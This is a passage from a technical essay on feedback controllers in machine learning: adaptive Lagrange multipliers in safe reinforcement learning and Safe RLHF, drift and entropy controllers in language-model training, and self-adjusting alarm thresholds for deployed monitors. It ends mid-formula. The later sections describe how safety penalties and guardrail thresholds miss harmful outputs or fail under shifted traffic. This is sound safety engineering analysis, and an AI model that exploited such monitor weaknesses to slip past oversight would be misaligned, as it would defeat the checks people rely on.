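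Itkin concludes that learning partly protects against delay because agents remember being punished. The experiment does not isolate memory, since the learning agents also observed their neighbors and whether they had recently been punished themselves. Learning could instead make delay more harmful when agents gain by timing their actions to the rule. In Bitcoin Cash, miners who switched at the right moment earned more, and a growing share of computing power did this under the emergency rule.

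## Safety penalties that adjust during reinforcement learning

Itkin's simulated agents faced a punishment that became more likely as more of them misbehaved. Engineers can set up a similar loop in reinforcement learning, which trains an AI system by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. If the system must also keep some measure of harm below a limit, the training software can apply an adjustable penalty for harm. This loop can oscillate for an entire training run even if harm is measured without delay.

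### The price of a violation

A typical exercise uses a simulated robot that earns reward for reaching a goal and incurs a cost whenever it touches a hazard. Engineers want as much reward as possible with an average cost per episode of no more than, say, 25. The usual method trains the robot to maximise

reward − λ × (cost − limit).

The price λ is the Lagrange multiplier. If it is too low, the robot ignores the hazards, and if it is too high, the robot avoids them so carefully that it earns little reward. Nobody knows the right value in advance, so the software updates it after each batch of experience:

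new λ = old λ + η × (measured cost − limit).

If an update would make the penalty weight negative, the software sets it to zero. The learning rate η controls how fast the weight changes. *Lagrangian Methods*, from the documentation for the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, warns that a high learning rate or starting weight can reduce reward, while low values can lead to violations.

Every update adds the latest excess to the multiplier, so the multiplier is a running sum of past excesses. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel pointed out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) that the standard update is therefore purely integral control.

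### Why the price overshoots

Write x for the excess cost and m for the multiplier. Suppose that the pursuit of reward raises the excess at a rate of 1, that the multiplier lowers it at a rate of m, and that the multiplier itself rises at K times the excess:

x' = 1 − m

m' = Kx.

Differentiating the first equation and inserting the second gives

x'' = −Kx,

which also describes a weight on a frictionless spring. The excess swings forever. The multiplier keeps rising for as long as the cost is above the limit, so it is highest at the moment the cost gets back to the limit, and it then pushes the cost well below. Its peak comes a quarter of a cycle after the peak in cost. Stooke and colleagues saw the same quarter-cycle shift in a real training run.

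Now let the multiplier also respond to the present excess, by adding a proportional term Px to the sum. Its rate of change becomes Kx + Px', and the equation becomes

x'' = −Px' − Kx.

The new term damps the swings like friction, and they disappear once P² reaches 4K. The table covers the first 20 time units of a run in which the excess and the multiplier both start at zero. The last column shows the total excess, counted only while the cost is above the limit.

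| K | P | Highest excess | Lowest excess | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.55 | −0.09 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.37 | 0 | 1.0 |

With K = 1 and no proportional term, the average cost over a full cycle equals the limit, although the cost is above the limit half the time.

Raising K makes the swings smaller and faster in this example, whereas a stronger correction made them worse in the delay equation. The results differ because this example leaves out delay and noise, both of which are present in real training.

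No choice of P brings the total violation below 1/K. The multiplier has to reach 1 to hold the excess at zero, and once the excess is zero, only the accumulated sum can keep the multiplier there. A multiplier that starts at zero can therefore reach the right value only through violations. Starting it higher would avoid some of them, if engineers had a good estimate of that value.

The multiplier cannot go below zero, because a negative multiplier would reward harm. This floor shrinks large swings but doesn't stop them. Suppose K = 1, P = 0 and training begins with the cost 3 above the limit. The multiplier climbs to 4.2 and drives the cost 3.2 below the limit. Swings of that size would continue forever if the multiplier could go negative. Instead, the multiplier reaches zero while the cost is still 3 below the limit, and it stays there while the cost climbs back. The cost then crosses the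 limit with no penalty in place, and from then on it swings between 1 above and 1 below. With P = 2, the same start leads to a single undershoot of 0.16.

Real training usually has some damping, because under a fixed multiplier the cost tends to settle at some level instead of rising forever. With this damping, a slow multiplier causes little or no oscillation, and the proofs that the standard method converges rely on updating the multiplier more slowly than the robot's behavior. Stooke and colleagues note that slow updates can lead to many violations before the penalty takes full effect.

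### The PID multiplier

Stooke and colleagues replaced the running sum with all three terms of a PID controller. After each batch, their algorithm calculates

λ = K_P × excess + K_I × sum of past excesses + K_D × rise in cost,

and sets λ to zero if the result is negative. It also keeps the sum itself from falling below zero, so a long cautious stretch does not build up credit that would delay the response to later violations.

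The last term counts only rises in cost, so it slows the cost's climb toward the limit without slowing its fall after a violation. In the spring example, a derivative term that responded to both rises and falls would divide the speed of every change by 1 + K_D. With K_D = 1, the cost would climb toward the limit half as fast, which is useful, but it would also come down half as fast after a violation.

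They tested the algorithm in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots cross an arena full of randomly placed hazards. The robots ranged from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints. In most of the tasks, the standard update made the cost oscillate, or overshoot and settle slowly. To compare methods, they added up how far the cost exceeded the limit at each update, so that cautious periods could not cancel out violations.

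In all four tasks studied in detail, adding a proportional term reduced this total over a wide range of K_I. Once K_I was above about 0.1, the integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference. Adding the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in the example shown.

Raising K_I alone also made the swings smaller and faster until they disappeared, as in the spring example, but the robots then earned less reward. The multiplier jumped between extremes in response to noise, so in some updates the robot learned almost nothing about its goal. With a proportional term and a moderate K_I, the multiplier stayed fairly steady and the reward stayed high. On the task where this setup and the standard update were compared directly, it gave combinations of high reward and low violation that the standard update did not reach at any K_I tested.

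The proportional term needs a smoothed signal. These experiments used a moving average that kept 95 percent of its old value at each update, so the signal was about 19 updates old on average. That delay is acceptable in runs of about 3,000 updates but would be serious in a short run.

The right gains also depend on the units of the reward. Multiplying all rewards by 10 has the same effect as dividing the gains by 10. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescaled the cost's influence on training to match the reward's, and the learning curves then stayed nearly the same over a hundredfold range of reward scales. However, they chose their gains by hand, and their results come from simulated robots, with four runs per setting in the main comparison.

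To keep a high multiplier from destabilizing training, the algorithm weights the cost by λ/(1 + λ) and the reward by 1/(1 + λ). The cost's weight is 0.90 at a multiplier of 9 and 0.99 at 99, so the higher multiplier hardly changes what the robot learns. But a multiplier of 99 has much further to fall before the penalty eases, which is the windup that Åström and Murray describe in cruise control. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) reports that the sum grows quickly when the limit is tight and the starting behavior is unsafe, and it replaces the sum with a weighted average. But once training settles, the average equals the present excess, so the multiplier can stay above zero only if some violation remains.

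### Momentum makes it worse

Most neural networks train with momentum, in which each step continues partly in the direction of earlier steps. Momentum can also be used to update the multiplier. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) proved in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* that the common forms of momentum are equivalent to a controller with a smoothed proportional term, and that positive momentum makes the proportional gain negative. In the spring example, a negative P amplifies the swings instead of damping them.

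They also tested their own PI controller on an image classifier in which each layer was supposed to keep at most 30 percent of its parameters active. Under the standard update, the multipliers overshot so far that the layers kept only about 2 to 25 percent active, and test accuracy was 84.1 percent. With the PI controller, the layers kept 28 to 30 percent active, and accuracy rose to 86.2 percent. The overshoot did not violate the limit, but it wasted capacity, much as an overly strict safeguard causes false refusals.

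The advantage was smaller in a test where a classifier had to give positive predictions at equal rates across groups of people. The standard update and the PI controller both ended with a largest violation of about 1.7 percent, compared with 20 percent for an unconstrained classifier. Without smoothing, the proportional term amplified measurement noise and made training unstable.

### Violations during training

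Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often the cost rose back above the limit after first reaching it. On Circle1, a navigation task for a simulated robot, the cost was above the limit in 44.7 percent of later timesteps under the standard update and 17.3 percent under PID control.

Without careful tuning, PID control did not consistently outperform other methods. In an extended comparison of eight tasks, the best method varied from task to task, and also with the cost limit within a single task. Spoor and colleagues used one set of gains with no derivative term, which they describe as the most common configuration, so their result is better evidence about default settings than about how well a tuned controller can work.

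*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposed a more elaborate controller. Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) estimates how much the cost is changing for reasons the controller does not model, such as changes in the robot's behavior, and corrects for it. It also starts with a looser target, near the current cost, and gradually tightens it to the real limit. The table shows the percentage of training spent violating the limit for several combinations of learning algorithm and task.

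| Algorithm and task | Standard update | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, CarPush | 68 | 62 | 42 |
| PPO, RacecarGoal | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| TRPO, CarPush | 55 | 45 | 29 |
| TD3, CarPush | 81 | 70 | 41 |
| DDPG, RacecarGoal | 71 | 72 | 68 |

Even the best of these runs spent more than a quarter of training above the limit, which is not apparent from the average costs. With TD3 and ADRC on CarPush, the average cost was 20.7. That is below the limit if the limit was 25, as is usual for such tasks, but the run exceeded the limit 41 percent of the time.

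The frequency and size of violations can also change by different amounts. For PPO on CarPush, PID control reduced the time in violation only from 68 to 62 percent, but it cut the average size of the violations from 21.5 to 12.4. ADRC reduced the time much further than PID control did, but its average violation was only slightly smaller, at 11.7. The standard deviations between runs for PPO on this task were 11 to 19 percentage points, so the six-point reduction from PID control could easily be due to chance.

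Much of the benefit of ADRC seems to come from the gradually tightening target. In a separate test on RacecarGoal, removing it raised PPO's time in violation from 33 to 65 percent. A looser target early in training keeps the errors small, so the multiplier builds up less before the robot has learned to avoid hazards. Changing one gain from 0.01 to 1 raised the time in violation from 20 to 70 percent, although Zhang and colleagues describe the method as robust to its settings. The 70 percent was still lower than the 79 percent under PID control.

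Whether violations during training matter depends on where the training takes place. A robot that learns in a real building can break something each time it exceeds the limit. A simulated robot does no damage. For simulated training, Spoor and colleagues suggest that it may make more sense to pick the best version saved during the run than to minimise violations during training. If engineers use the last version instead, whether it keeps to the limit depends on where the cost was in its oscillation when training stopped.

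### Training language models to be harmless

*Safe RLHF* (2023) uses an adjusting multiplier in training a language model. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to write responses that score highly on a second model fitted to people's preferences. For Safe RLHF, crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the researchers used these judgments to build a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The cost model scores harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below zero.

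The multiplier follows the rule

ln(new λ) = ln(old λ) + α × old λ × excess cost,

where the excess cost comes from a moving average of the cost model's scores. The logarithm keeps the multiplier above zero. For small steps, the rule amounts to subtracting α times the excess from 1/λ, so it is still a form of integral control. But its speed depends strongly on the multiplier's present value. For the same excess, a multiplier of 0.1 moves about a hundred times more slowly than a multiplier of 1. After a long harmless stretch, the penalty could therefore be slow to respond to new harm.

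The team trained Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, in three rounds. On the team's evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08 percent of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45 percent of the final model's. The adjusting multiplier was only one reason for the improvement. Each round also used new preference data, and before the second and third rounds researchers attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful responses, then added those prompts to the training. The 2.45 percent figure describes only the final model, so it doesn't show whether the harm rate oscillated during training.

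A separate experiment tested the multiplier more directly by training models with seven fixed weights on the safety penalty, from 0.01 to 100. The lowest and highest weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adjusting multiplier, according to GPT-4's judgments. This is evidence for adjusting the weight during training, but the experiment didn't compare the standard update with a PI or PID controller.

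The limit applies to the average cost, so very harmless responses can offset harmful ones. In the second and third rounds, the team required an average of −3 or lower instead of zero, which leaves a margin. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that the method still doesn't guarantee how likely the finished model is to meet the limit, and develops a version meant to do so with high probability.

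Harmful text written during training normally goes only to the scoring models, so for a chatbot the final version matters more than the violations along the way. Oscillation is still a problem, because a company releases one model, which may come from any point in the cycle. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) shows that standard updates generally guarantee only that the average over the run approaches the right solution, while the latest model may keep circling it. In the spring example, the average excess is zero and the average multiplier is right, but the excess keeps swinging.

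### When the scorer is wrong

*Safety as a Budget* (2026) identifies two other faults in models that take both images and text. One is bias in the scorer that measures harm. Suppose the limit is 5 harmful responses per hundred, and the scorer wrongly flags 8 harmless ones in every hundred. The measured rate stays above 5, so the multiplier keeps rising throughout training, however harmless the model becomes. If the scorer instead misses most of the harm, the multiplier may stay at zero.

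The other fault can stop the multiplier from affecting the model at all. GRPO, a common training method, compares several responses to the same prompt and divides the differences in their scores by the spread within the group. If the responses are equally helpful but differ in harm, doubling the multiplier doubles both the differences and the spread, so the result stays the same and the software keeps adjusting the multiplier to no effect. *SafeDojo* (2026), on robots controlled by vision-language models, avoids this cancellation by standardising the reward and the cost separately before combining them.

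*Safety as a Budget* corrects the bias by labeling a few hundred training responses and using them to calibrate the scorer. It also changes the training step so that the multiplier no longer cancels out. On new prompts, 4.8 percent of responses were harmful, compared with 8.9 percent under standard GRPO, and the rate was lower in every repetition. The comparison tests the whole method, so it does not show how much each change contributed.

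### Alternatives to an adjusting price

A fixed penalty cannot oscillate by itself, but someone has to find the right value. Spoor and colleagues tested 25 fixed multipliers on each task, training ten times with each one, and found that the best value differed widely between tasks. The standard update matched the best fixed value on two of their first four tasks and beat it on the other two. A fixed value can also miss its target badly, as on Circle1, where the multiplier they selected for a cost limit of 25 produced an average cost of 4.75.

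*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty that applies only to cost above the limit. In the spring example, any such penalty greater than 1 would stop the cost at the limit, so engineers need a value that is large enough rather than exactly right. This works less well if the measurement is delayed. With a delay of one time unit, the cost rises 1 above the limit before the penalty starts. A penalty of 10, chosen to make sure it is large enough, then pushes the cost 9 below the limit before the penalty ends.

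Another option is to keep the multiplier and add a penalty on the square of the excess. In the spring example, this has the same damping effect as a proportional term. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) adds such a penalty to a method that generates a robot's actions with a diffusion model. It reports stable training and costs within the limit on every task tested. Stooke and colleagues caution that a squared penalty changes how the model itself trains, and that in complicated problems it can also introduce a term that weakens the damping.

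Optimistic updates correct each step with a prediction of the next one. The 2026 work on last-iterate convergence proves that, under its assumptions, they bring both the latest model and the average of the models over training to the right solution. They are simpler to tune than a PID controller because they need no extra gain. *CSPO* (2026) identifies the extra settings as the drawback of PID control.

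But a method with no separate damping gain may damp too little. Sohrabi and colleagues show that an optimistic update of the multiplier is a PI controller with equal proportional and integral gains. If both gains are 0.01 per update in a step-by-step version of the spring example, each swing lasts about 63 updates and is only about 27 percent smaller than the last. Raising the proportional gain alone to 0.2 removes the swings. The language-model version also applies the optimistic correction to the model's own updates, which should add some damping.

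*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and balances reward against estimated harm while the model writes its responses. Engineers can correct a poorly chosen balance faster because they don't have to retrain the model. The balance still depends on a learned measure of harm, and bias in that measure would distort it just as it distorts an adjusting multiplier.

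## Controllers for drift and randomness in language-model training

The multipliers in the previous section respond to a score for harm. Engineers who train language models also regulate how far the model has drifted from its starting version and how varied its outputs are, neither of which measures harm directly. Some of their rules correct slowly and others in large jumps, and training often uses outputs from an older version of the model.

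### What drift and entropy measure

The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For outputs sampled from the trained model,

drift = average of ln(output's probability under the trained model / its probability under the starting model).

At a drift of 6, a typical output is about 400 times as probable under the trained model as under the starting one. Entropy measures variety:

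entropy = average of −ln(output's probability under the trained model).

It is zero if the model always gives the same output. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, refusing and complying, and the starting model refuses 99 percent of the time.

| Trained model refuses | Drift | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 1.61 | 0.69 |
| 1% | 4.50 | 0.06 |

The model in the last row does the opposite of the starting model but has exactly the same entropy.

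*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used RLHF to fine-tune GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and penalized drift from the original model. The reward model had been trained mostly on the original model's text, so its scores became less reliable as the text changed. The penalty also kept the text varied, coherent and on topic. Allowing more drift raised the reward but made the text less natural.

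A model with very low entropy gives nearly the same answer every time, so it rarely finds a better one by trial and error. If entropy is too high, the outputs become noisy and training can become unstable.

### Two percent or a factor of two

A fixed penalty does not produce a fixed drift. Ziegler's team found that runs with the same penalty but different random seeds could end up with quite different drift, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments it therefore adjusted the penalty β after each update:

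new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error),

where the error is (drift − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2. The penalty can thus change by at most 2 percent per update. Ziegler and colleagues call this a proportional controller, but because each update multiplies the previous penalty, past errors accumulate. It is integral control of the penalty's logarithm.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives a faster rule. PPO, the method it introduced, trains a model several times on each batch of experience, so one version penalizes drift to keep the model from changing too much at once. The penalty doubles if the drift is more than 1.5 times the target, halves if the drift is less than the target divided by 1.5, and otherwise stays the same.

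Suppose the target is 6 and the measured drift is 12. Under Ziegler's rule, the error is 1, which the limit reduces to 0.2, so the penalty rises by 2 percent. If the drift stays high, the penalty takes 35 updates to double. Under the PPO rule, the penalty doubles in a single update because 12 is above the upper limit of 9.

The table shows the drift after each update if doubling the penalty immediately halves the drift.

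| Update | Ziegler's rule | PPO rule, current measurement | PPO rule, measurement one update old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 11.8 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 11.3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 10.9 | 6 | 12 |
| 6 | 10.7 | 6 | 12 |
| 7 | 10.4 | 6 | 6 |

Ziegler's rule may correct drift slowly, and the PPO rule may make it swing. If the PPO rule uses a measurement one update old, drift cycles between 12 and 3 forever. Drift can also cycle without any delay if it is more sensitive to the penalty. For example, if doubling the penalty cuts drift to a quarter, drift falls from 12 to 3, below the lower limit of 4, and then returns to 12. Ziegler's rule has a gain of 0.1 near the target in the table's example, so by the formula for the weekly threshold, small swings would grow only if the measurements were at least 16 updates old.

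However, Ziegler's team measured drift as the total distance from the starting model, which builds up over many updates, while the PPO team measured the distance between the model before and after a single update, with targets of 0.003 to 0.03. The single-update distance starts from zero each time, so a sudden change in the penalty has less time to do damage. If engineers applied the doubling rule to total drift, and the drift took ten updates to return within the limits, the penalty would grow about a thousandfold.

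A slow rule can still overshoot at the start of training. The drift begins at zero, so Ziegler's rule lowers the penalty until the drift reaches its target. If this takes 100 updates at the maximum rate, the penalty falls to 13 percent of its initial value, which may be far too low. But runs of 2 million samples, in batches of 512 or 1,024, lasted about 2,000 to 4,000 updates, which left time to correct the penalty.

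Schulman and colleagues report that large misses under the doubling rule were rare and that the penalty adjusted quickly, but adapting the penalty helped little. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, adaptive penalties scored 0.68 to 0.74 and fixed ones 0.62 to 0.72. Clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set percentage in one round of training, scored up to 0.82.

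### Who still penalises drift

Several recent recipes for training models to reason have dropped the penalty on total drift. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this penalty on a model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained the model with a fixed penalty of 0.001, then continued either with the same penalty or with none. When they kept the penalty, it pulled the model back toward its starting version, and the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, barely improved further. They left the penalty out of all their released models.

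The drift penalty is also less necessary when the reward comes from checking answers against known solutions. In *EntroPIC*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with known answers and set the penalty to zero. Checking an answer doesn't require a learned reward model, so one of Ziegler's reasons for limiting drift doesn't apply.

*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) reports in its survey of related work that training recipes differ in how they use the drift penalty. DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model, kept it. Two other 2025 recipes, DAPO and LOOP, removed it because it limits how much a model can learn. Another recipe periodically resets the reference version, so that the penalty applies only to recent drift. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) weights the penalty by how certain the old model was, which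 worked better than the standard penalty on addition problems.

Adaptive penalties are also still in use. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) doubled the gain of Ziegler's rule, so the penalty can change by up to 4 percent per update. *PowerGenie* (2026), a system that designs power-converter circuits, penalises drift from a frozen starting version of the model and multiplies the penalty by a factor that grows exponentially with the error. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) keeps the PPO rule for drift within an update, with a target of 0.02, and holds the penalty between 0.01 and 5, a range that takes nine doublings to cross.

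### Skywork's entropy rule

Many of these recipes now focus on entropy instead. The simplest way to keep it high is to add an entropy bonus to the reward, but He's team found that hardly any fixed bonus worked for long. In tests on one model, a coefficient of 0.0001 let entropy fall toward zero, while coefficients of 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01 all eventually made it rise sharply, and the model collapsed. The right value also depended on the data. With a coefficient of 0.001, entropy fell steadily on one set of mathematics problems and rose steadily on another.

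The Skywork rule therefore adjusts the coefficient of the entropy bonus, using a target entropy of 0.2 per token (a word or part of a word), about as much uncertainty as an even choice among 1.2 tokens. At each training step, the coefficient rises by 0.005 if entropy is below the target and falls by 0.005 if it is above. The bonus applies only while entropy is at or below the target, so the rule sets a floor for entropy but does not push it down when it is above the target.

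A single step of 0.005 is as large as one of the fixed coefficients that made the model collapse. Much of the rule's stability probably comes from the switch, which removes the bonus as soon as entropy passes the target.

The formula in the report also allows windup. Entropy often starts above the target, and the running sum that sets the coefficient would then keep falling below zero. After 100 such steps it would be −0.5, and it would need another 100 steps below the target to get back to zero. The report says the coefficient applied in training is never negative, but that alone would not stop the sum from falling, so an implementation has to stop the sum at zero too.

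He and colleagues used the rule on three models with 7 or 32 billion parameters and released versions from steps 1,000 to 2,160. In the longest run, entropy generally stayed at or above the target while the AIME score rose steadily. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with no entropy control, using only fresh outputs. After 2,700 steps it scored 69.2 percent on AIME 2024, close to the 70.2 percent of the released general 7-billion-parameter model, so the controller may add little when the training data is fresh.

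*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) compared an adaptive bonus with a constant one. The scores were similar, but with the constant bonus, entropy rose sharply midway through training, and the model wrote longer responses with repeated reasoning that did not raise its score.

### EntroPIC's proportional-integral rule

EntroPIC can push entropy in either direction. It relies on the fact that reinforcing correct answers tends to lower entropy, while penalising wrong answers tends to raise it. At each step it calculates

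α = 1 × (entropy − target) + 0.01 × (sum of past differences).

The training software then multiplies the weight of correct answers by 1 + α and the weight of wrong answers by 1 − α, but only for tokens the model gave a probability above 95 percent. If entropy is too low, α is negative, so wrong answers count for more and entropy rises. If the error stays constant, the integral term takes 100 steps to become as large as the proportional term.

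Yang's team proves that the proportional term is enough when all outputs are fresh, but that older outputs add a constant push, which leaves a lasting error unless there is also an integral term. The proof for fresh outputs assumes that entropy would stay at the target without any correction. That assumption failed in the team's own uncontrolled run, where entropy dropped sharply after about 1,000 steps even with fresh outputs. The integral term is therefore probably useful with fresh outputs too.

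The main test trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, for about 2,000 steps with a target of 0.1. The table gives average results on six mathematics benchmarks. The runs with partly stale outputs used four updates per batch.

| Outputs | Controller | Accuracy (%) | Problems solved at least once in several tries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | None | 55.2 | 73.2 |
| Fresh | Skywork's rule | 56.9 | 75.2 |
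| Fresh | EntroPIC | 58.7 | 77.0 |
| Partly stale | None | 49.3 | 69.4 |
| Partly stale | EntroPIC, proportional only | 52.2 | 72.2 |
| Partly stale | EntroPIC | 54.7 | 73.2 |

With fresh outputs, EntroPIC held entropy at the target, while Skywork's rule kept it above the target. The difference in their accuracy is less certain. In a separate comparison of targets, EntroPIC with the same target of 0.1 reached only 57.4 percent accuracy and solved 72.5 percent of problems at least once. The main table uses the best saved version from each run, which may explain part of the gap between the two sets of EntroPIC results, but EntroPIC's 1.8-point lead over Skywork's rule could also be chance.

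Training on fresh outputs with no controller worked slightly better than training on stale outputs with the full controller. Yang and colleagues say that EntroPIC may not help much where fresh outputs already keep entropy stable, and that someone still has to choose the target.

### Successors in 2026

*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, from an Apple-led team, tested two more controllers, both of which use the model's initial entropy as the target. REPO adds a term that favors less probable tokens. It doubles the term's strength at each iteration when entropy is too low and halves it when entropy is too high. When the strength reaches its minimum, the sign flips and the term starts to reduce entropy. Unlike the PPO rule, REPO has no dead band, so the strength changes at almost every iteration, even when entropy is close to the target.

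ADAPO instead adjusts how much a single round of training may raise a token's probability. It starts with a limit of 28 percent and multiplies that limit by 1.05 or 0.95 at each step, keeping it between 20 and 32 percent. The limit can fall from the top of that range to the bottom in ten steps.

The team trained Qwen-3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics and on AppWorld, a set of tasks in which a model operates simulated apps. Standard GRPO lost nearly 90 percent of its entropy, while the two controllers kept entropy steady and scored higher than the methods they modified. However, some of the published curves average several runs, which can hide swings that happen at different times in different runs.

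A rounding error mattered as much as the controllers. Common training software rounds the model's outputs in a way that lowers entropy. When Petrenko and colleagues corrected the rounding and used a more precise number format, entropy under DAPO rose rapidly on the same task where it had previously collapsed. With the more precise format, a method that used only fresh outputs and no entropy controller got the best AppWorld results, 79 percent on the normal test and 71 percent on the harder one.

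Some methods don't try to hold entropy constant. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) includes a strategy that alternately raises and lowers entropy throughout training while letting it decline gradually overall. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) aims to control the change in entropy at every step.

### Old outputs and infrequent tests

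Engineers may train on stale outputs because generating new ones is slow. For Skywork's 32-billion-parameter model, generation took 72 percent of the training time and updates only 9 percent. Adding hardware has diminishing returns because each batch has to wait for its longest response. Going from 32 to 256 GPUs only reduced the time to generate 1,024 responses from 375 to 205 seconds. Engineers can avoid the wait by making several updates on each batch or running generation and training in parallel, but then the model learns partly from outputs that an earlier version generated.

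He et al. tested the first option with one, two or four updates per batch. With two or four, entropy fell to very small values within a few steps and test scores stopped improving consistently. With one, learning was slower but the final scores were higher. Dividing a batch into four also makes each update noisier, so they also tested equally small batches of fresh outputs. Entropy did not collapse, which suggests that the old outputs caused the collapse in the earlier tests.

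With four updates per batch, Skywork's entropy rule kept entropy from collapsing but not from becoming unstable, and the Skywork team advises against using the rule in that setting. They suspect that the entropy bonus raises the probability of many unsuitable tokens. Delay could also explain the instability, because the rule measures entropy once per batch and then uses the same setting for all four updates. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the bonus from that of the delay.

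A reward model can also be out of date. In Ziegler's online experiments, the team trained the reward model before the start and retrained it 19 times as new human judgments arrived. For summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the language model trained this way 71 percent of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on judgments of the original model's writing. For the simpler task of continuing a text in a given style, retraining made no clear difference.

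Tests of the model's abilities are much less frequent than measurements of drift or entropy. Yang's team ran a validation test every 20 steps and saved a version of the model every 100. At about nine minutes a step, a problem visible only in validation could go unnoticed for three hours, and one visible only in tests of saved versions for nearly 16 hours. Infrequent tests can also miss swings completely. A behavior that rises and falls once every 100 steps would look constant in versions saved every 100 steps.

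### Steady readings do not show safe behavior

Holding drift or entropy steady does not show that a model's behavior is safe. Both are averages over many outputs, so a large change on a few prompts hardly affects them. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 asks for something dangerous, and the model goes from refusing 99 percent of such requests to refusing 1 percent, while its other responses stay the same. Average drift rises by only 0.0045, and entropy does not change.

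A model can also learn bad habits while a drift penalty is in force. Ziegler's summarisation models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Human judges preferred these summaries even to ones written by people, possibly because copying made accuracy easy to check. The penalty kept the model close to its starting version but couldn't change what the judges rewarded.

Good results on the trained task don't show that a model has kept its other abilities. Yang's team compared three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained further on mathematics. On a coding benchmark, two of them fell from 28.3 percent to 0.4 and 0 percent, while the EntroPIC version rose to 40.9 percent. The training recipes also differed in other ways, so entropy control may not be the reason for the gap.

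Entropy can also swing without any controller. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trained models to do household tasks in a text-based simulation and to shop on a simulated website. As a model improved, its successful and failed attempts became more alike, so penalising the failures also made the successes less likely. Entropy rose, the attempts became more varied, and the model could again learn to tell good attempts from bad ones, after which the cycle repeated.

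During the surges, the models repeated sentences and chose product features that were not on the page. These faults could persist after entropy had fallen and accumulate over later cycles, much like the hysteresis described for fish stocks. Li and colleagues reduced the surges by training the model to represent correct and incorrect attempts differently. In one case, this raised the success rate to 80 percent, where standard training had ended at zero.

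## Alarm thresholds that reset themselves from monitoring results

After releasing a model, a company can change a monitor's alarm threshold much faster than it can retrain the model. Researchers have developed rules that adjust such thresholds automatically, the best known of which is adaptive conformal inference. Its average error rate has been proven to approach the target, but the proof doesn't limit how widely the error rate can swing along the way.

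### Missed violations and false alarms

As in the weekly example, a monitor with a lower alarm threshold catches more violations but also flags more legitimate outputs, which someone may have to review. *ConformalGuard* (2026), on language models that screen emails for phishing, gives an example in which a false-alarm rate of 1 percent sends analysts 500 legitimate emails a day and a rate of 4 percent sends them 2,000. If the same people produce the labels that set the threshold, lowering it gives them more alarms to review and so lengthens the rule's lag.

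Conformal prediction sets the threshold from past scores. For a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, engineers score a set of legitimate examples and pick the level that only 1 percent of them exceed. This works if new cases resemble the old ones. On emails like those used for calibration, the conformal threshold stayed within the 1 percent target, while other methods missed it by 1.2 percentage points on average.

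The threshold can fail quickly when legitimate use changes. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes an AI agent guardrail whose threshold flagged none of 192 legitimate replies from each of two models, Luna and Sol. On new kinds of legitimate request, it flagged 7.8 percent of Luna's replies and 35.9 percent of Sol's. It also caught only 1 of the 19 Luna replies it was meant to catch, down from 11 before calibration raised the threshold.

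In a test of agents' tool calls, *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) found that under high noise, recalibrating thresholds during use cut violations to about half the level under fixed thresholds. The paper suggests recalibrating only when the measured change in traffic is nearly large enough to push the old threshold over its error budget, which amounts to a dead band.

### Adaptive conformal inference

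Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a correction after every case. Their method produces a range or set of possible outcomes, and an error is an outcome outside it. The rule is

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ × (α − err(t)),

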